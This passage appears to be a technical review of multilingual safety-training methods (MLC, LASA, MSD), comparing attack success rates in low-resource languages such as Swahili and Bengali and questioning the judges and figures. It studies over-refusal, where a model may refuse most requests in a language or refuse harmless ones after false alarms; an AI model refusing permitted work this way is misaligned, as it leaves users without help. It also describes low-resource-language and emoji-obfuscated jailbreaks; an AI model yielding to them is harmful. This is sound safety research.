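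The consistency term treats English like any other language, although Bu and colleagues describe the method as moving other languages towards a strong anchor. The term would fall just as much if the English representation moved towards the Swahili one. MPO has a separate penalty for changes to the English representation, whereas in MLC only the safety loss on English responses constrains it.

### Safety in the ten training languages

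Bu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on the 2,835 filtered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, updating all of each model's weights. In the main runs, L_align was DPO on the English pairs, so a run with DPO alone shows how much English training achieves by itself. These are the safety rates for Qwen on the 180 test prompts:

| Language | Original model | English DPO | English DPO + MLC |
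|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.33% | 99.44% | 99.44% |
| Chinese | 96.11% | 98.33% | 96.67% |
| Russian | 93.33% | 97.22% | 97.78% |
| Japanese | 92.22% | 97.78% | 98.33% |
| Arabic | 93.89% | 96.11% | 98.33% |
| Bengali | 53.33% | 70.56% | 95.00% |
| Urdu | 33.89% | 50.56% | 92.78% |
| Pashto | 21.11% | 30.00% | 91.11% |
| Kurdish | 12.22% | 17.22% | 97.22% |
| Swahili | 6.11% | 7.22% | 92.78% |
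| Mean | 59.55% | 66.44% | 95.94% |

English DPO helped in Bengali and Urdu but hardly at all in Swahili. With MLC, every language exceeded 90%, and the standard deviation between languages fell from 36 percentage points to 3. (One table in the paper prints the final variance ten times too large.)

The low starting rates make the original model look more dangerous than it was. The judge for this test has no separate category for nonsense, so an incoherent Swahili answer can count as unsafe. On MultiJail, where the judge can label an answer invalid, the original Qwen gave unsafe answers to 30.79% of the Swahili prompts, far below the 93.89% that this table implies. Qwen is weak in Swahili. Qin and colleagues found that it scored 34.88% on the Swahili version of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Much of the jump from 6.11% to 92.78% may therefore come from coherent refusals replacing incoherent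 text.

Pairwise agreement (PAG), the share of language pairs with the same verdict on a prompt, rose from 0.504 to 0.970. The final figure is slightly too high to come from the same verdicts as the safety rates. Pashto had 16 unsafe answers and English only one, so at least 15 prompts must have different verdicts in those two languages. Adding up these minimum differences over all 45 pairs limits PAG to at most 0.967. The discrepancy is tiny for this model but larger for a smaller Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, where the paper reports 0.991 and the maximum is 0.972. Agreement clearly rose a lot, but the exact values are unreliable.

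### Unseen languages

MultiJail tests prompts from a different source, and five of its ten languages were absent from the training: Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. Here the figures are attack success rates:

| Model and training | Five seen languages | Five unseen languages | Javanese alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 17.27% | 8.06% | 10.16% |
| Qwen, English DPO | 10.54% | 3.62% | 4.13% |
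| Qwen, English DPO + MLC | 0.70% | 0.51% | 0.32% |
| Gemma, original | 4.38% | 4.13% | 6.67% |
| Gemma, English DPO | 2.73% | 2.79% | 5.71% |
| Gemma, English DPO + MLC | 0.32% | 0.38% | 0.00% |

After training, Qwen gave unsafe answers to only eight of the 1,575 prompts in unseen languages, and the reproductions of SDRRL and MPO on the same data gave many more. But English DPO alone accounts for more than half of Qwen's improvement in these languages. The unseen languages also had lower unsafe rates than the seen ones before any training, because the seen group includes the two worst, Bengali and Swahili.

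Javanese is the only low-resource language among the five. Its unsafe rate in Qwen started at 10.16%, about a third of the rate in Bengali or Swahili, so it was an easier case. It also shares many words with Indonesian, which Qwen handles well. Gemma provides somewhat better evidence. English DPO prevented only three of Gemma's 21 unsafe Javanese answers, while MLC prevented all of them. Even so, a claim that MLC protects unseen low-resource languages depends on one language and a few dozen answers.

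A stricter test would leave out each language in turn, retrain the model on the rest, and measure how safe its responses are in the omitted language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) ran such a test on Gemma-2-9B for a different method, which trains only selected parts of the network. Applying the test to MLC would show whether safety in Pashto or Kurdish still improves when the model has seen no training prompts in that language.

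A test by another team gave more modest results. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *One Anchor for All*, compared their own method with MLC on three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They trained with data in six languages and tested four more: Arabic, Finnish, Norwegian and Russian. These are the attack success rates when the harmful content was in the text of the prompt:

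| Model | Seen, original | Seen, MLC | Unseen, original | Unseen, MLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 18.43% | 10.09% | 21.29% | 14.55% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 14.65% | 4.95% | 18.56% | 9.67% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.82% | 10.55% | 33.01% | 8.89% |

MLC helped in every case, but it removed only about a third of Qwen's unsafe answers in the unseen languages. Part of the difference from the original results comes from a strict judge that counted any answer not rated plainly safe as a successful attack. With Llama Guard as the judge, the rates after MLC were between 3.79% and 8.01% across all ten languages. Shi and colleagues also had less reason to tune a competing method than their own. Still, the near-zero rates on MultiJail may not carry over to newer models and other data. Also, none of the four unseen languages in this test is low-resource.

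### Smaller models and other training losses

MLC also worked on smaller versions of Qwen 2.5. With 1.5 billion parameters, the mean safety rate rose from 50.17% to 66.50% with English DPO and to 94.11% with MLC. With 3 billion, it rose from 53.67% to 63.67% and 92.45%. The smallest model's rate in Urdu rose from 7.22% to 95.56% with MLC. In English, however, that model was safe on 95.56% of prompts with MLC and 98.89% with DPO alone, a difference of six prompts.

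After English DPO, safety rates varied more between languages in the larger models. Bu and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that small models rely more on a representation shared by all languages, while larger models develop separate representations. The largest model in the MLC experiments had 9 billion parameters, so nobody has shown that MLC overcomes this variation in still larger models, where it might be greater.

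Because L_cons is a separate term, trainers can add it to other safety losses. Bu and colleagues also combined it with SFT, SimPO and ORPO, and in every case it made the model safer in low-resource languages. The gains were larger with DPO and SimPO than with SFT and ORPO. Bu and colleagues conclude that MLC transfers the safety learned in English to other languages, so a less effective English safety loss limits the result in all of them.

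### General ability

Beyond safety, Bu and colleagues tested only multiple-choice knowledge questions. Scores on English MMLU barely changed, from 76.37% to 76.30% for Qwen and from 74.34% to 73.58% for Gemma. On the multilingual version, Qwen fell from 55.16% to 52.66%, while Gemma rose from 49.25% to 54.61%. Qwen's drop was about the same in the five training languages as in the nine others.

They suggest that Gemma was more resilient because it is the stronger multilingual model. Resilience could explain a stable score, but not a gain of more than five points from training on harmful prompts. The gain was also larger in languages absent from the training (48.05% to 55.20%) than in the others. Gemma may simply have become better at formatting its answers the way the scoring program requires.

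A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether the model can still write in a language, and losing that ability is one of the more likely kinds of damage. The model has to read the question but answers with a letter, so it could keep its score even if it could no longer write a paragraph of Swahili.

Bu and colleagues tried several variants of the method on Qwen, and together these show how safety and multilingual ability trade off:

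| Training | Mean safety rate | English MMLU | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.55% | 76.37% | 55.16% |
| English DPO | 66.44% | 76.22% | 54.59% |
| DPO + MLC | 95.94% | 76.30% | 52.66% |
| MLC without the projection | 98.11% | 76.55% | 47.35% |
| MLC with an autoencoder as the projection | 83.17% | 76.54% | 47.37% |
| All-pairs cosine loss instead of singular values | 98.05% | 76.17% | 45.92% |

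Without the projection, the loss acts directly on the model's vectors, and safety improves but the multilingual test score falls by about five points. The projection seems to constrain the model less, because only the projected part of each vector has to match. The autoencoder, a more complex projection that must also reconstruct the original vector, did worse on both measures and left Swahili at 58.89%.

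The cosine variant was two points safer than MLC but almost seven points worse on the multilingual test. Bu and colleagues call it a harder constraint, and the two-language figures above suggest why. The cosine loss keeps pulling vectors together even when they are already similar, which may erase differences between languages that the model still needs. The singular values are therefore not essential for safety, but using them does less damage to multilingual performance.

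Changing the constants led to the same trade-off. The safety rate peaked at a λ of around 0.8, but multilingual MMLU had already begun to fall by that point. With λ between 0.2 and 0.4, multilingual MMLU was higher than in the original model, but safety improved less. A higher temperature also raised safety and lowered the multilingual score.

The choice of layer matters most for understanding what MLC does. The safety rate and PAG rose as Bu and colleagues moved the loss to deeper layers, and both peaked at the last few. Multilingual MMLU was highest with the middle-to-late layers and dropped at the final one. The last few layers are next to the output, where the model is already selecting its first words. If MLC worked by passing on a shared understanding of harm, one might expect it to work best in the middle layers, where translations of a prompt resemble one another most.

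### Answers in English

The paper prints a few answers from before and after the training, including replies to a Bengali question about how to mail anthrax and whether to wear gloves. The original model replied in Bengali with muddled instructions that described anthrax as innocuous. After MLC, it replied in English that there seemed to be a misunderstanding. It called anthrax a deadly disease, but took the question to be partly about email and treated the Bengali spelling of "gloves" as an unknown word.

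One test prompt was a Swahili question about which country to bomb if one had to choose. The original model named Kenya, then digressed to maize. After MLC training, the model replied in English that the question appeared to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it "in English or another language".

Bu and colleagues report that after MLC, the model often answers prompts in low-resource languages in English, although they give no rate. They expect the model to become less capable in those languages because the consistency loss acts on the final layer. English answers are a likely result because all the training responses are in English and the consistency loss makes the final vector of a Swahili prompt resemble that of an English one. The model will therefore tend to begin its answer with an English word.

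Unlike Krasnodębska and colleagues with RefusEU, Bu and colleagues did not check which language the replies were in, so their results don't show how many of the safe Pashto or Kurdish answers are in a language the user can read.

### Refusal or understanding?

Bu and colleagues also observe that, in low-resource languages, the model blocks harmful queries instead of giving unsafe instructions when it is very uncertain what they mean. But a model that blocks queries because it is uncertain cannot block only the harmful ones. The Swahili answer about rephrasing contains nothing specific to bombing, and the model might well have given the same answer to someone asking for a recipe.

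The high safety rates have two possible explanations. MLC may have taught the model to recognise harm in languages where it previously could not, or to refuse most requests in those languages. The two safety tests used only harmful prompts, so either would produce the same scores.

Nothing in the training loss favours the first explanation over the second. The consistency term only compares translations of the same prompt, so it would reach its minimum even if the model gave every prompt in every language the same vector. The English safety loss does little to prevent this, because each of its examples is a prompt that drew an unsafe answer from some model, and a refusal would be a safe response to nearly all of them. Adding harmless prompts with helpful English answers would push the model to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, but Bu and colleagues did not try this.

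The experiment on translation quality is also ambiguous. Bu and colleagues damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short, inserting irrelevant characters or adding unrelated text. The mean safety rate was 96.56%, no lower than the 95.94% with clean translations, while multilingual MMLU fell from 52.66% to 45.84%. Using NLLB instead of GPT-4o as the translator gave a similar result, with a safety rate of 96.83% and an MMLU score of 47.81%. Bu and colleagues conclude that safety is a high-level property of meaning that moderate noise does not disturb. That could be right, since most of the sentences were intact. But we would also expect this result if the model had learned to refuse Pashto prompts regardless of their content, because a damaged Pashto sentence is still recognisably Pashto.

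Some evidence favours real understanding. A model that refused everything in Bengali or Swahili would score close to zero on multilingual MMLU, and Qwen still scored 48.51% in the languages it had trained on. This rules out only the most extreme blanket refusal, since exam questions look nothing like requests for help. The Bengali answer about anthrax shows that the model understood at least the dangerous word. The high PAG also suggests understanding. If the remaining unsafe answers fell on random prompts in each language, PAG would be about 0.92, so a value near 0.97 means that the model tends to fail on the same prompts in several languages. A model that ignored content would not be expected to do that. However, the reported value is higher than the safety rates allow, and the judge may have marked the same prompts harshly in every language.

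To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test the model before and after MLC on harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, in the same languages. Suppose the original model gives useful answers to 60 of 100 harmless Bengali prompts. If it still answers about 60 after MLC while refusing the harmful ones, it can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. If it answers only 10, it has mostly learned to refuse Bengali requests.

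A 30% refusal rate on harmless prompts after MLC would mean little without the original model's rate for comparison, because these rates vary greatly between models and between test sets. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused 9.8% of harmless prompts on average in low-resource languages. In *TukaBench* (2026), which covers English and African languages, the rate was often near 50%.

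*TukaBench* also sorts the answers to harmless prompts into compliance, refusal and deflection (an off-target or incoherent answer). Deflection was more common in the African languages than in English. The category matters for MLC because a request to rephrase the question in English is not exactly a refusal, and a judge that checked only for refusals could miss it. The test should also record the language of each answer.

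The materials for such a test already exist. Bu and colleagues have released their code and training data, so others can retrain the models. The MSafeTemp dataset from *How I Aligned Your Model* has matching harmful and harmless prompts in Bengali, Urdu and Swahili, and it exposed this problem in Olmo after SFT. Human raters disputed many of its harmless labels, which is another reason to look at the change from the original model instead of the final rate.

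Bengali would be a better test language than Swahili. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen scores 46.24% on the Bengali version of MMLU, so it can answer some harmless questions before the training. In Swahili, the original Qwen may give so few useful answers that MLC could hardly reduce their number.

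## LASA: attaching safety to the layer where meaning outweighs language

MLC needs translated prompts in every language it trains on, and SDRRL and MPO also need translated responses. LASA, short for language-agnostic semantic alignment, needs neither in the languages it is meant to protect. Yang and colleagues asked whether safety training in a few high-resource languages could make a model safe in Swahili or Bengali without any safety training in those languages. Like Deng and colleagues, they blame unsafe responses in such languages on safety training that covers fewer languages than the model understands. LASA therefore attaches safety to a layer in the middle of the network, where a prompt and its translations have the most similar representations.

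### Finding the layer

The first of LASA's three stages finds that layer with the silhouette score, a standard measure of how cleanly a set of points falls into groups. For a single point x, the score is

s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from x to the other members of its own group, and b is the average distance from x to the members of the nearest other group. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is high when x is close to its own group and far from the rest, and negative when x is closer to another group than to its own. The score S of a whole grouping is the average over all points.

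At each layer, Yang and colleagues calculate S twice for the same representations, once with each question grouped with its translations and once with all prompts in a language grouped together. They then choose

L* = the layer with the largest value of S_question − S_language

and call it the semantic bottleneck.

Suppose there are three questions, each written in three languages, so each layer has nine points, one per prompt. In one layer, translations of the same question are 2 apart and all other pairs are 5 apart. In another layer, prompts in the same language are 2 apart and all other pairs are 5 apart.

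| Layer | S_question | S_language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations are close | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prompts in one language are close | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

LASA would choose the first layer. In real models, the difference is largest between 43% and 68% of the way through the network. The bottleneck is layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 32B both have 64 layers, but their bottlenecks are at layers 29 and 42, so developers have to locate the bottleneck in each model by measurement.

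The search requires some translated questions, and the paper's illustration uses English, Swahili and Bengali. The low-resource languages may therefore have influenced the choice of layer, but the search does not change the model's weights.

### From a classifier to a refusal

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues freeze the model and train a small neural network on the representations at the bottleneck to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This classifier is tiny, at well under 1% of the model's size. It turns a prompt's representation into a single number z, and its loss is

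L = −[ s log σ(z) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(z)) ]

where s is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the logistic function. If z is 2, the classifier gives a probability of 0.88 that the prompt is harmful. The loss is then 0.13 if the prompt really is harmful and 2.13 if it is not.

Classifiers on a shared layer predate LASA. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose a layer by how much more similar translations were to each other than unrelated sentences were, which gave layer 57 for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a small classifier there to detect harmful prompts and left the model itself unchanged. On four toxicity tests, the classifier was right 73.4% of the time at that layer and 59.1% at the last one.

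LASA's third stage trains the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. Yang and colleagues adapted the loss from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*. KTO uses a frozen reference model, as DPO does, but instead of pairs it needs only single responses, each marked desirable or undesirable. Training makes desirable responses more likely relative to that reference and undesirable ones less likely, and the effect fades once a response is far enough in the right direction. (The equation printed in the LASA paper does not show that the direction reverses for undesirable responses.)

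In that equation, the model's answer depends on the prompt x and the number z, but in practice the model never receives z. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts an English note before the answer to tell the model that the query is harmful and that it should refuse and reply safely in the user's language. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

The classifier therefore has to keep running after training, which makes LASA partly a filter. MLC and MPO change only the model's weights. Anyone running their own copy of a LASA model could leave the classifier out.

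### Results in languages without safety training

Yang and colleagues used safety data from PKU-SafeRLHF and general instructions from another collection. GPT-4o rewrote the safe responses as explicit refusals and translated the data into Chinese and Korean. LASA and all the methods it was up against learned from English, Chinese and Korean only. The tests used MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, both in ten languages. These are the attack success rates for most of the methods:

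| Model and training | MultiJail, Swahili | MultiJail, Bengali | MultiJail, average | HarmBench, Swahili | HarmBench, Bengali | HarmBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 56% | 27% | 12.5% | 86% | 52% | 25.1% |
| + SFT | 51% | 13% | 7.4% | 67% | 16% | 10.3% |
| + KTO | 57% | 11% | 7.8% | 73% | 28% | 13.5% |
| + ORPO | 45% | 12% | 6.4% | 56% | 14% | 7.5% |
| + MPO | 46% | 16% | 8.1% | 72% | 32% | 14.7% |
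| + LASA | 13% | 5% | 2.5% | 25% | 16% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 46% | 39% | 21.0% | 58% | 65% | 28.4% |
| + SFT | 38% | 16% | 7.3% | 45% | 29% | 9.7% |
| + KTO | 19% | 9% | 3.4% | 25% | 15% | 5.4% |
| + ORPO | 28% | 13% | 5.1% | 23% | 15% | 4.3% |
| + MPO | 28% | 14% | 5.3% | 31% | 19% | 7.6% |
| + LASA | 8% | 5% | 1.7% | 16% | 17% | 3.9% |

LASA's clearest gain is for Qwen in Swahili. On MultiJail, the six other methods left between 44% and 57% of answers unsafe, hardly better than the original model, while LASA left 13%. On HarmBench, a quarter of the Swahili answers were still unsafe after LASA.

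LASA's advantage is smaller or absent elsewhere. On HarmBench in Bengali, it did no better than ORPO with either model. Llama's HarmBench average was 3.9% with LASA and 4.3% with ORPO. Nearly all the rates are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language in each test, so gaps of two or three points mean little. MPO was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had no Swahili or Bengali pairs to train on.

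GPT-4o judged the answers and, as in MLC's main safety test, had no separate label for meaningless ones. In a check of 200 Llama answers, its verdicts matched human ones 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili, the language that matters most here. Some of the answers that Yang and colleagues present as successes are barely coherent. For example, Qwen with LASA answered a Swahili question about where to find instructions for printing an untraceable gun with "Peacefully and without loss" (in the paper's translation), followed by a statement that it had received no instructions for handling or publishing firearms. The answer is harmless and, unlike many of the replies after MLC, is in Swahili.

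Yang and colleagues also tested larger versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. The average attack success rate stayed at about 4% for all of them. These averages cover ten languages, most of them easy cases, so they are weak evidence about Swahili.

### How much the classifier contributes

Yang and colleagues also replaced KTO with SFT and ORPO in the third stage. Setting those runs beside the same losses without a classifier shows how much the classifier adds. These are the Swahili attack success rates, averaged over the two tests:

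| Loss | Qwen2.5 7B, loss alone | Qwen2.5 7B, with LASA | Llama 3.1 8B, loss alone | Llama 3.1 8B, with LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.0% | 15.5% | 41.5% | 19.0% |
| KTO | 65.0% | 19.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| ORPO | 50.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 18.5% |

The classifier lowered the rate in all six comparisons, with larger reductions in Qwen, where ordinary training had transferred worst. Yang and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss makes little difference. This is true of the ten-language averages but not of Swahili, where Qwen's rate was 15.5% with SFT and 28.5% with ORPO.

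The LASA paper did not test the classifier and its note on a model without the third stage. An instruction-tuned model might well obey an English note to refuse, and if so, a developer could get much of the benefit without retraining the model. The paper also did not give the other methods the same note, so its main results compare a trained model that has a filter with trained models that don't.

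Results worsened as the classifier was moved from the bottleneck towards either end of Llama's network. The average attack success rate was 8.0% with the classifier on the final layer, compared with 2.8% at the bottleneck and 4.4% for KTO with no classifier. MLC worked best near the final layer, where the model starts its answer, but LASA needs a layer where a classifier can use an English request to recognise its Swahili equivalent.

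Oddly, a badly placed classifier did worse than none, possibly because the third stage teaches the model to rely on the note. If harmful training prompts nearly always come with a warning, the model may learn to treat a prompt without one as harmless, which would make it more likely than before to comply with harmful requests that the classifier misses. Yang and colleagues do not examine this, but a developer could test it by switching the classifier off and measuring the attack success rate in English.

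### General ability and harmless requests

LASA had little effect on most tests of general ability. These are the multilingual scores (the paper's headings for the last two tests appear to be swapped, and the table corrects this):

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, LASA | Qwen, original | Qwen, LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge, %) | 48.50 | 50.00 | 48.78 | 58.28 |
| MGSM (school maths, %) | 66.32 | 67.28 | 61.12 | 59.40 |
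| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.69 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.21 |

Qwen's MMLU score rose by almost ten points, which is too much to be new knowledge from safety training. As with Gemma's gain after MLC, the increase may only reflect better formatting. Qwen's other two scores fell slightly.

Neither the paper nor its appendices include a test of over-refusal. Yang and colleagues restrict the method to requests that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless, and leave out those where the right response depends on how the model answers. As with MLC, the scores on general tests show only that the model doesn't refuse everything. A false alarm is a serious error in LASA because the note explicitly tells the model to refuse a harmless request.

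Balani and Panda (2026) give reason to expect false alarms in low-resource languages. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, they trained linear classifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's representations of harmful and harmless English prompts, applied them to nine other languages, and measured AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, the AUC was 0.991 in Swahili, almost as high as in English. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, the AUC was 0.997 in English but 0.786 in Swahili, 0.791 in Telugu and 0.561 in Amharic. A classifier that caught most harmful Swahili prompts would therefore also flag many harmless ones that resemble them.

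Part of the drop could come from translation. A small version of NLLB translated the prompts, and one mistranslated word can erase the difference between killing a computer process and killing a person. Balani and Panda compared languages whose translations scored equally well on an automatic measure and still found a much larger drop in Telugu than in Vietnamese or Arabic, although such a measure can miss a single crucial word. Their classifier for the harder test also differed from LASA's. It used layer 23, four layers after LASA's bottleneck in the same model, while LASA's classifier learned from three languages. LASA's classifier might do better, but nobody has tested it on prompts like these.

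### Safety and comprehension

A classifier trained on English, Chinese and Korean can recognise a harmful Swahili request only if the model represents its meaning well enough. Yang and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the model's score on the Swahili version of MMLU, and fitted this curve to the Qwen2.5 models:

safety accuracy = c × (1 − a × e^(−b × MMLU accuracy))

The constant c is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as knowledge increases, b sets how quickly it gets there, and a sets how far below the ceiling it starts. The paper does not give their values, but made-up ones show the shape of the curve. With c at 0.95, a at 1.5 and b at 5, a model that scores 25% on MMLU, the level of guessing, would have a safety accuracy of 54%. Each further ten points on MMLU would add less, raising it to 70%, 80% and then 86%, so the first improvements in Swahili help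 the most.

If the relationship holds, a developer could improve safety in Swahili by teaching the model more Swahili, without any Swahili safety data. Protection would then grow along with the model's ability to help with a crime in Swahili. A model would be hazardous if it could already give such help while its classifier was still inaccurate. Qwen2.5 7B may be close to this, since it gave unsafe answers to a quarter of the Swahili HarmBench prompts even after LASA.

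The fit is very close (R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect), but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper lists six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so the curve probably fits three adjustable constants to six points. Larger models are also better at nearly everything, so the fit cannot separate knowledge of Swahili from general ability. For Thai and for Qwen3, the average R² was about 0.90.

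Verma and colleagues avoid the problem of model size by comparing languages within a single model, Llama 3.3 70B. Their classifier was generally more accurate in languages where the model was also better at telling positive from negative film reviews. But it sometimes detected harmful prompts fairly well in languages where the model classified the reviews little better than chance. Comprehension seems to limit safety only loosely, perhaps because a few recognisable words are often enough to identify a harmful request.

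Some of the remaining failures may come from a poorly placed harmfulness cut-off rather than poor comprehension. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, prompts in low-resource languages get lower harmfulness scores than the same prompts in high-resource ones, even where harmful and harmless prompts remain well separated. A cut-off learned from English, Chinese and Korean would then be too high for Swahili. In that study, one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the target language often gave a better cut-off. LASA could use the same correction, but it would then need some data in the target language.

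A model can also understand every word of a request and still miss the harm. Yang and colleagues tested this with requests written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, LASA cut the attack success rate from 29% to 3%. When the emoji only hinted at the meaning, LASA cut it from 33% to 11%, and ORPO did better, at 4%. LASA's classifier uses a representation from the middle of the network, before the model can work out what a puzzling request means. A Hausa question about a toxic local product could be missed in the same way, because nothing in its wording is harmful.

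## MSD: distilling from English without response data

LASA and MLC train on written responses in at least one language, but multilingual self-distillation (MSD), which Qin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs only prompts and their translations. MSD copies the probabilities that a model assigns to each token when given the English prompt, whereas SDRRL, the earlier form of self-distillation, copies translated English answers.

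### One model in two roles

A model is more likely to refuse a harmful Bengali request if the English translation comes with it. MSD trains the model to behave as if the translation were always there.

Training uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen. It receives the Bengali prompt, the English version and an instruction to reason in English. The other copy, the student, receives only the Bengali prompt. At each position in an answer, both copies compute probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In outline, the loss is

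L = Σ_t w_t × D( P_teacher(· | x, x*, C, y_<t), P_student(· | x, y_<t) )

where x is the target-language prompt, x* is its English version, C is the instruction, and y_<t is the answer up to position t. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and w_t is a weight for each position. Only the student's weights change. After training, the developer discards the teacher, and the model no longer needs the translation.

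Researchers first used this set-up for reasoning problems. According to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), the teacher typically gets a verified solution that the student does not. *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) gives the teacher both an English translation of the problem and an English reference solution. MSD leaves out the solution, which for a harmful prompt would be a written refusal.

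The two versions of MSD differ in which copy generates the answer y. In the off-policy version, the teacher generates it and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. The student therefore trains on better text than its own, but when it later answers a user, it has to continue from its own earlier words, which the teacher might never have generated. The on-policy version avoids this mismatch because the student generates the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position, including those after a mistake.

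### Weighting the tokens that matter

Most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety. Qin and colleagues therefore give a position more weight if the teacher predicts the next token confidently and the student's prediction differs. They measure confidence by the entropy over the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

A simplified example with made-up numbers and only two possible tokens at each position shows the effect. Certainty is 1 minus the teacher's entropy in bits. Disagreement is the difference between the two copies' probabilities for the teacher's most probable token. The weight is certainty times disagreement.

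| Position in the answer | Teacher | Student | Certainty | Disagreement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot" or "can" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| "but" or "however" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| A word both copies expect | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The student's predictions differ from the teacher's almost as much at "but" as at "cannot". However, the "but" position gets little weight because the teacher assigns similar probabilities to "but" and "however".

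The contrast is smaller in the real runs. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which parts of the student's answers determined whether they were safe, without showing it the weights. In the published examples, those parts have average weights of 0.18 to 0.22, and the rest have 0.10 to 0.12. For example, in an answer to a gambler in jail, the refusal to help with borrowing money has a weight of 0.211, and the clause that introduces the advice on counselling has 0.113.

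The weighting lowered the attack success rate in every comparison, but most of the improvement came from MSD without weights. Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail was 21.21% before MSD, 3.33% after on-policy MSD without weights, and 2.03% with them.

### Results in ten languages

Qin and colleagues trained four models on XSafety prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. They tested them on MultiJail and on 500 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, which GPT-4o translated, in the ten MultiJail languages. Six of these were absent from the training: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. GPT-4o graded the answers, and both unsafe and invalid ones counted as successful attacks. These are the MultiJail results:

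| Model and training | Bengali (seen) | Swahili (unseen) | Javanese (unseen) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 13.97% | 69.52% | 39.37% | 21.21% |
| + off-policy MSD | 0.63% | 6.03% | 11.11% | 2.92% |
| + on-policy MSD | 2.22% | 4.13% | 5.08% | 2.03% |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 49.52% | 32.06% | 9.52% | 22.03% |
| + off-policy MSD | 20.32% | 13.65% | 4.13% | 8.86% |
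| + on-policy MSD | 5.71% | 3.17% | 1.27% | 2.48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 34.92% | 99.05% | 15.56% | 20.26% |
| + off-policy MSD | 10.79% | 53.33% | 14.29% | 10.41% |
| + on-policy MSD | 5.40% | 33.33% | 3.81% | 5.94% |
| Qwen 3 8B, original | 22.22% | 94.92% | 19.68% | 21.68% |
| + off-policy MSD | 4.76% | 63.81% | 17.46% | 9.90% |
| + on-policy MSD | 3.81% | 67.62% | 16.83% | 10.04% |

For Llama 3, the Swahili rate fell from 69.52% to 4.13% even though the training included no Swahili, not even prompts. On-policy training did better on average for three of the four models, and the two versions were about equal for Qwen 3.

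The best of the eleven other methods in the study averaged between 6.09% and 12.44%, depending on the model. The comparison probably favours MSD, because GPT-4o wrote the safe and unsafe responses for MPO and the other preference methods. MPO's designers used the model's own refusals, and a safety-trained model such as GPT-4o may not write very convincing unsafe responses.

MSD's lead over the best alternative also depends on the judge, though its large improvement over the untrained models holds with both judges. When GPT-5.5 regraded the PKU-SafeRLHF answers, MSD still cut Llama 3's average from 12.17% to between 1% and 2%. But on Qwen 3, its advantage over SDRRL almost disappeared. GPT-4o had scored SDRRL at 9.12% and the two versions of MSD at 6.54% and 7.62%, whereas GPT-5.5 scored SDRRL at 4.61% and MSD at 4.81% and 4.21%.

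Five people also checked a sample of 1,956 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of them. They read English machine translations, though, so they could not tell whether an answer was written in good Swahili.

The models kept their general ability after MSD. On-policy MSD left Llama 3's score on multilingual MMLU almost unchanged (48.17% before, 48.16% after), whereas SFT on GPT-4o's safe responses lowered it to 17.65%. Qwen 3's average on multilingual school mathematics rose from 64.87% to 74.04%. Its English score rose from 51.60% to 84.00%, which looks more like a change in how the model presents its answers than an improvement in mathematical skill.

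### What went wrong in Swahili on Qwen 3

Off-policy MSD left Qwen 3 with a Swahili attack success rate of 63.81%, mostly because the rate includes invalid responses as well as unsafe ones. Of the 315 answers, 180 (57.14%) were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant, 21 (6.67%) were unsafe and 114 were safe. The rate therefore doesn't show that Qwen 3 is far more dangerous than Llama 3. On-policy MSD gave a similar split, with 60.95% of answers invalid and 6.67% unsafe.

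Qin and colleagues conclude that the high rate comes from Qwen 3's weak Swahili rather than a failure of safety. That is mostly right, but the unsafe rate of 6.67% is low partly because it counts all 315 answers, including 180 invalid ones. Of the 135 answers that made sense, 21 were unsafe, or about one in six. If Qwen 3 wrote better Swahili, some of the invalid answers would presumably be unsafe.

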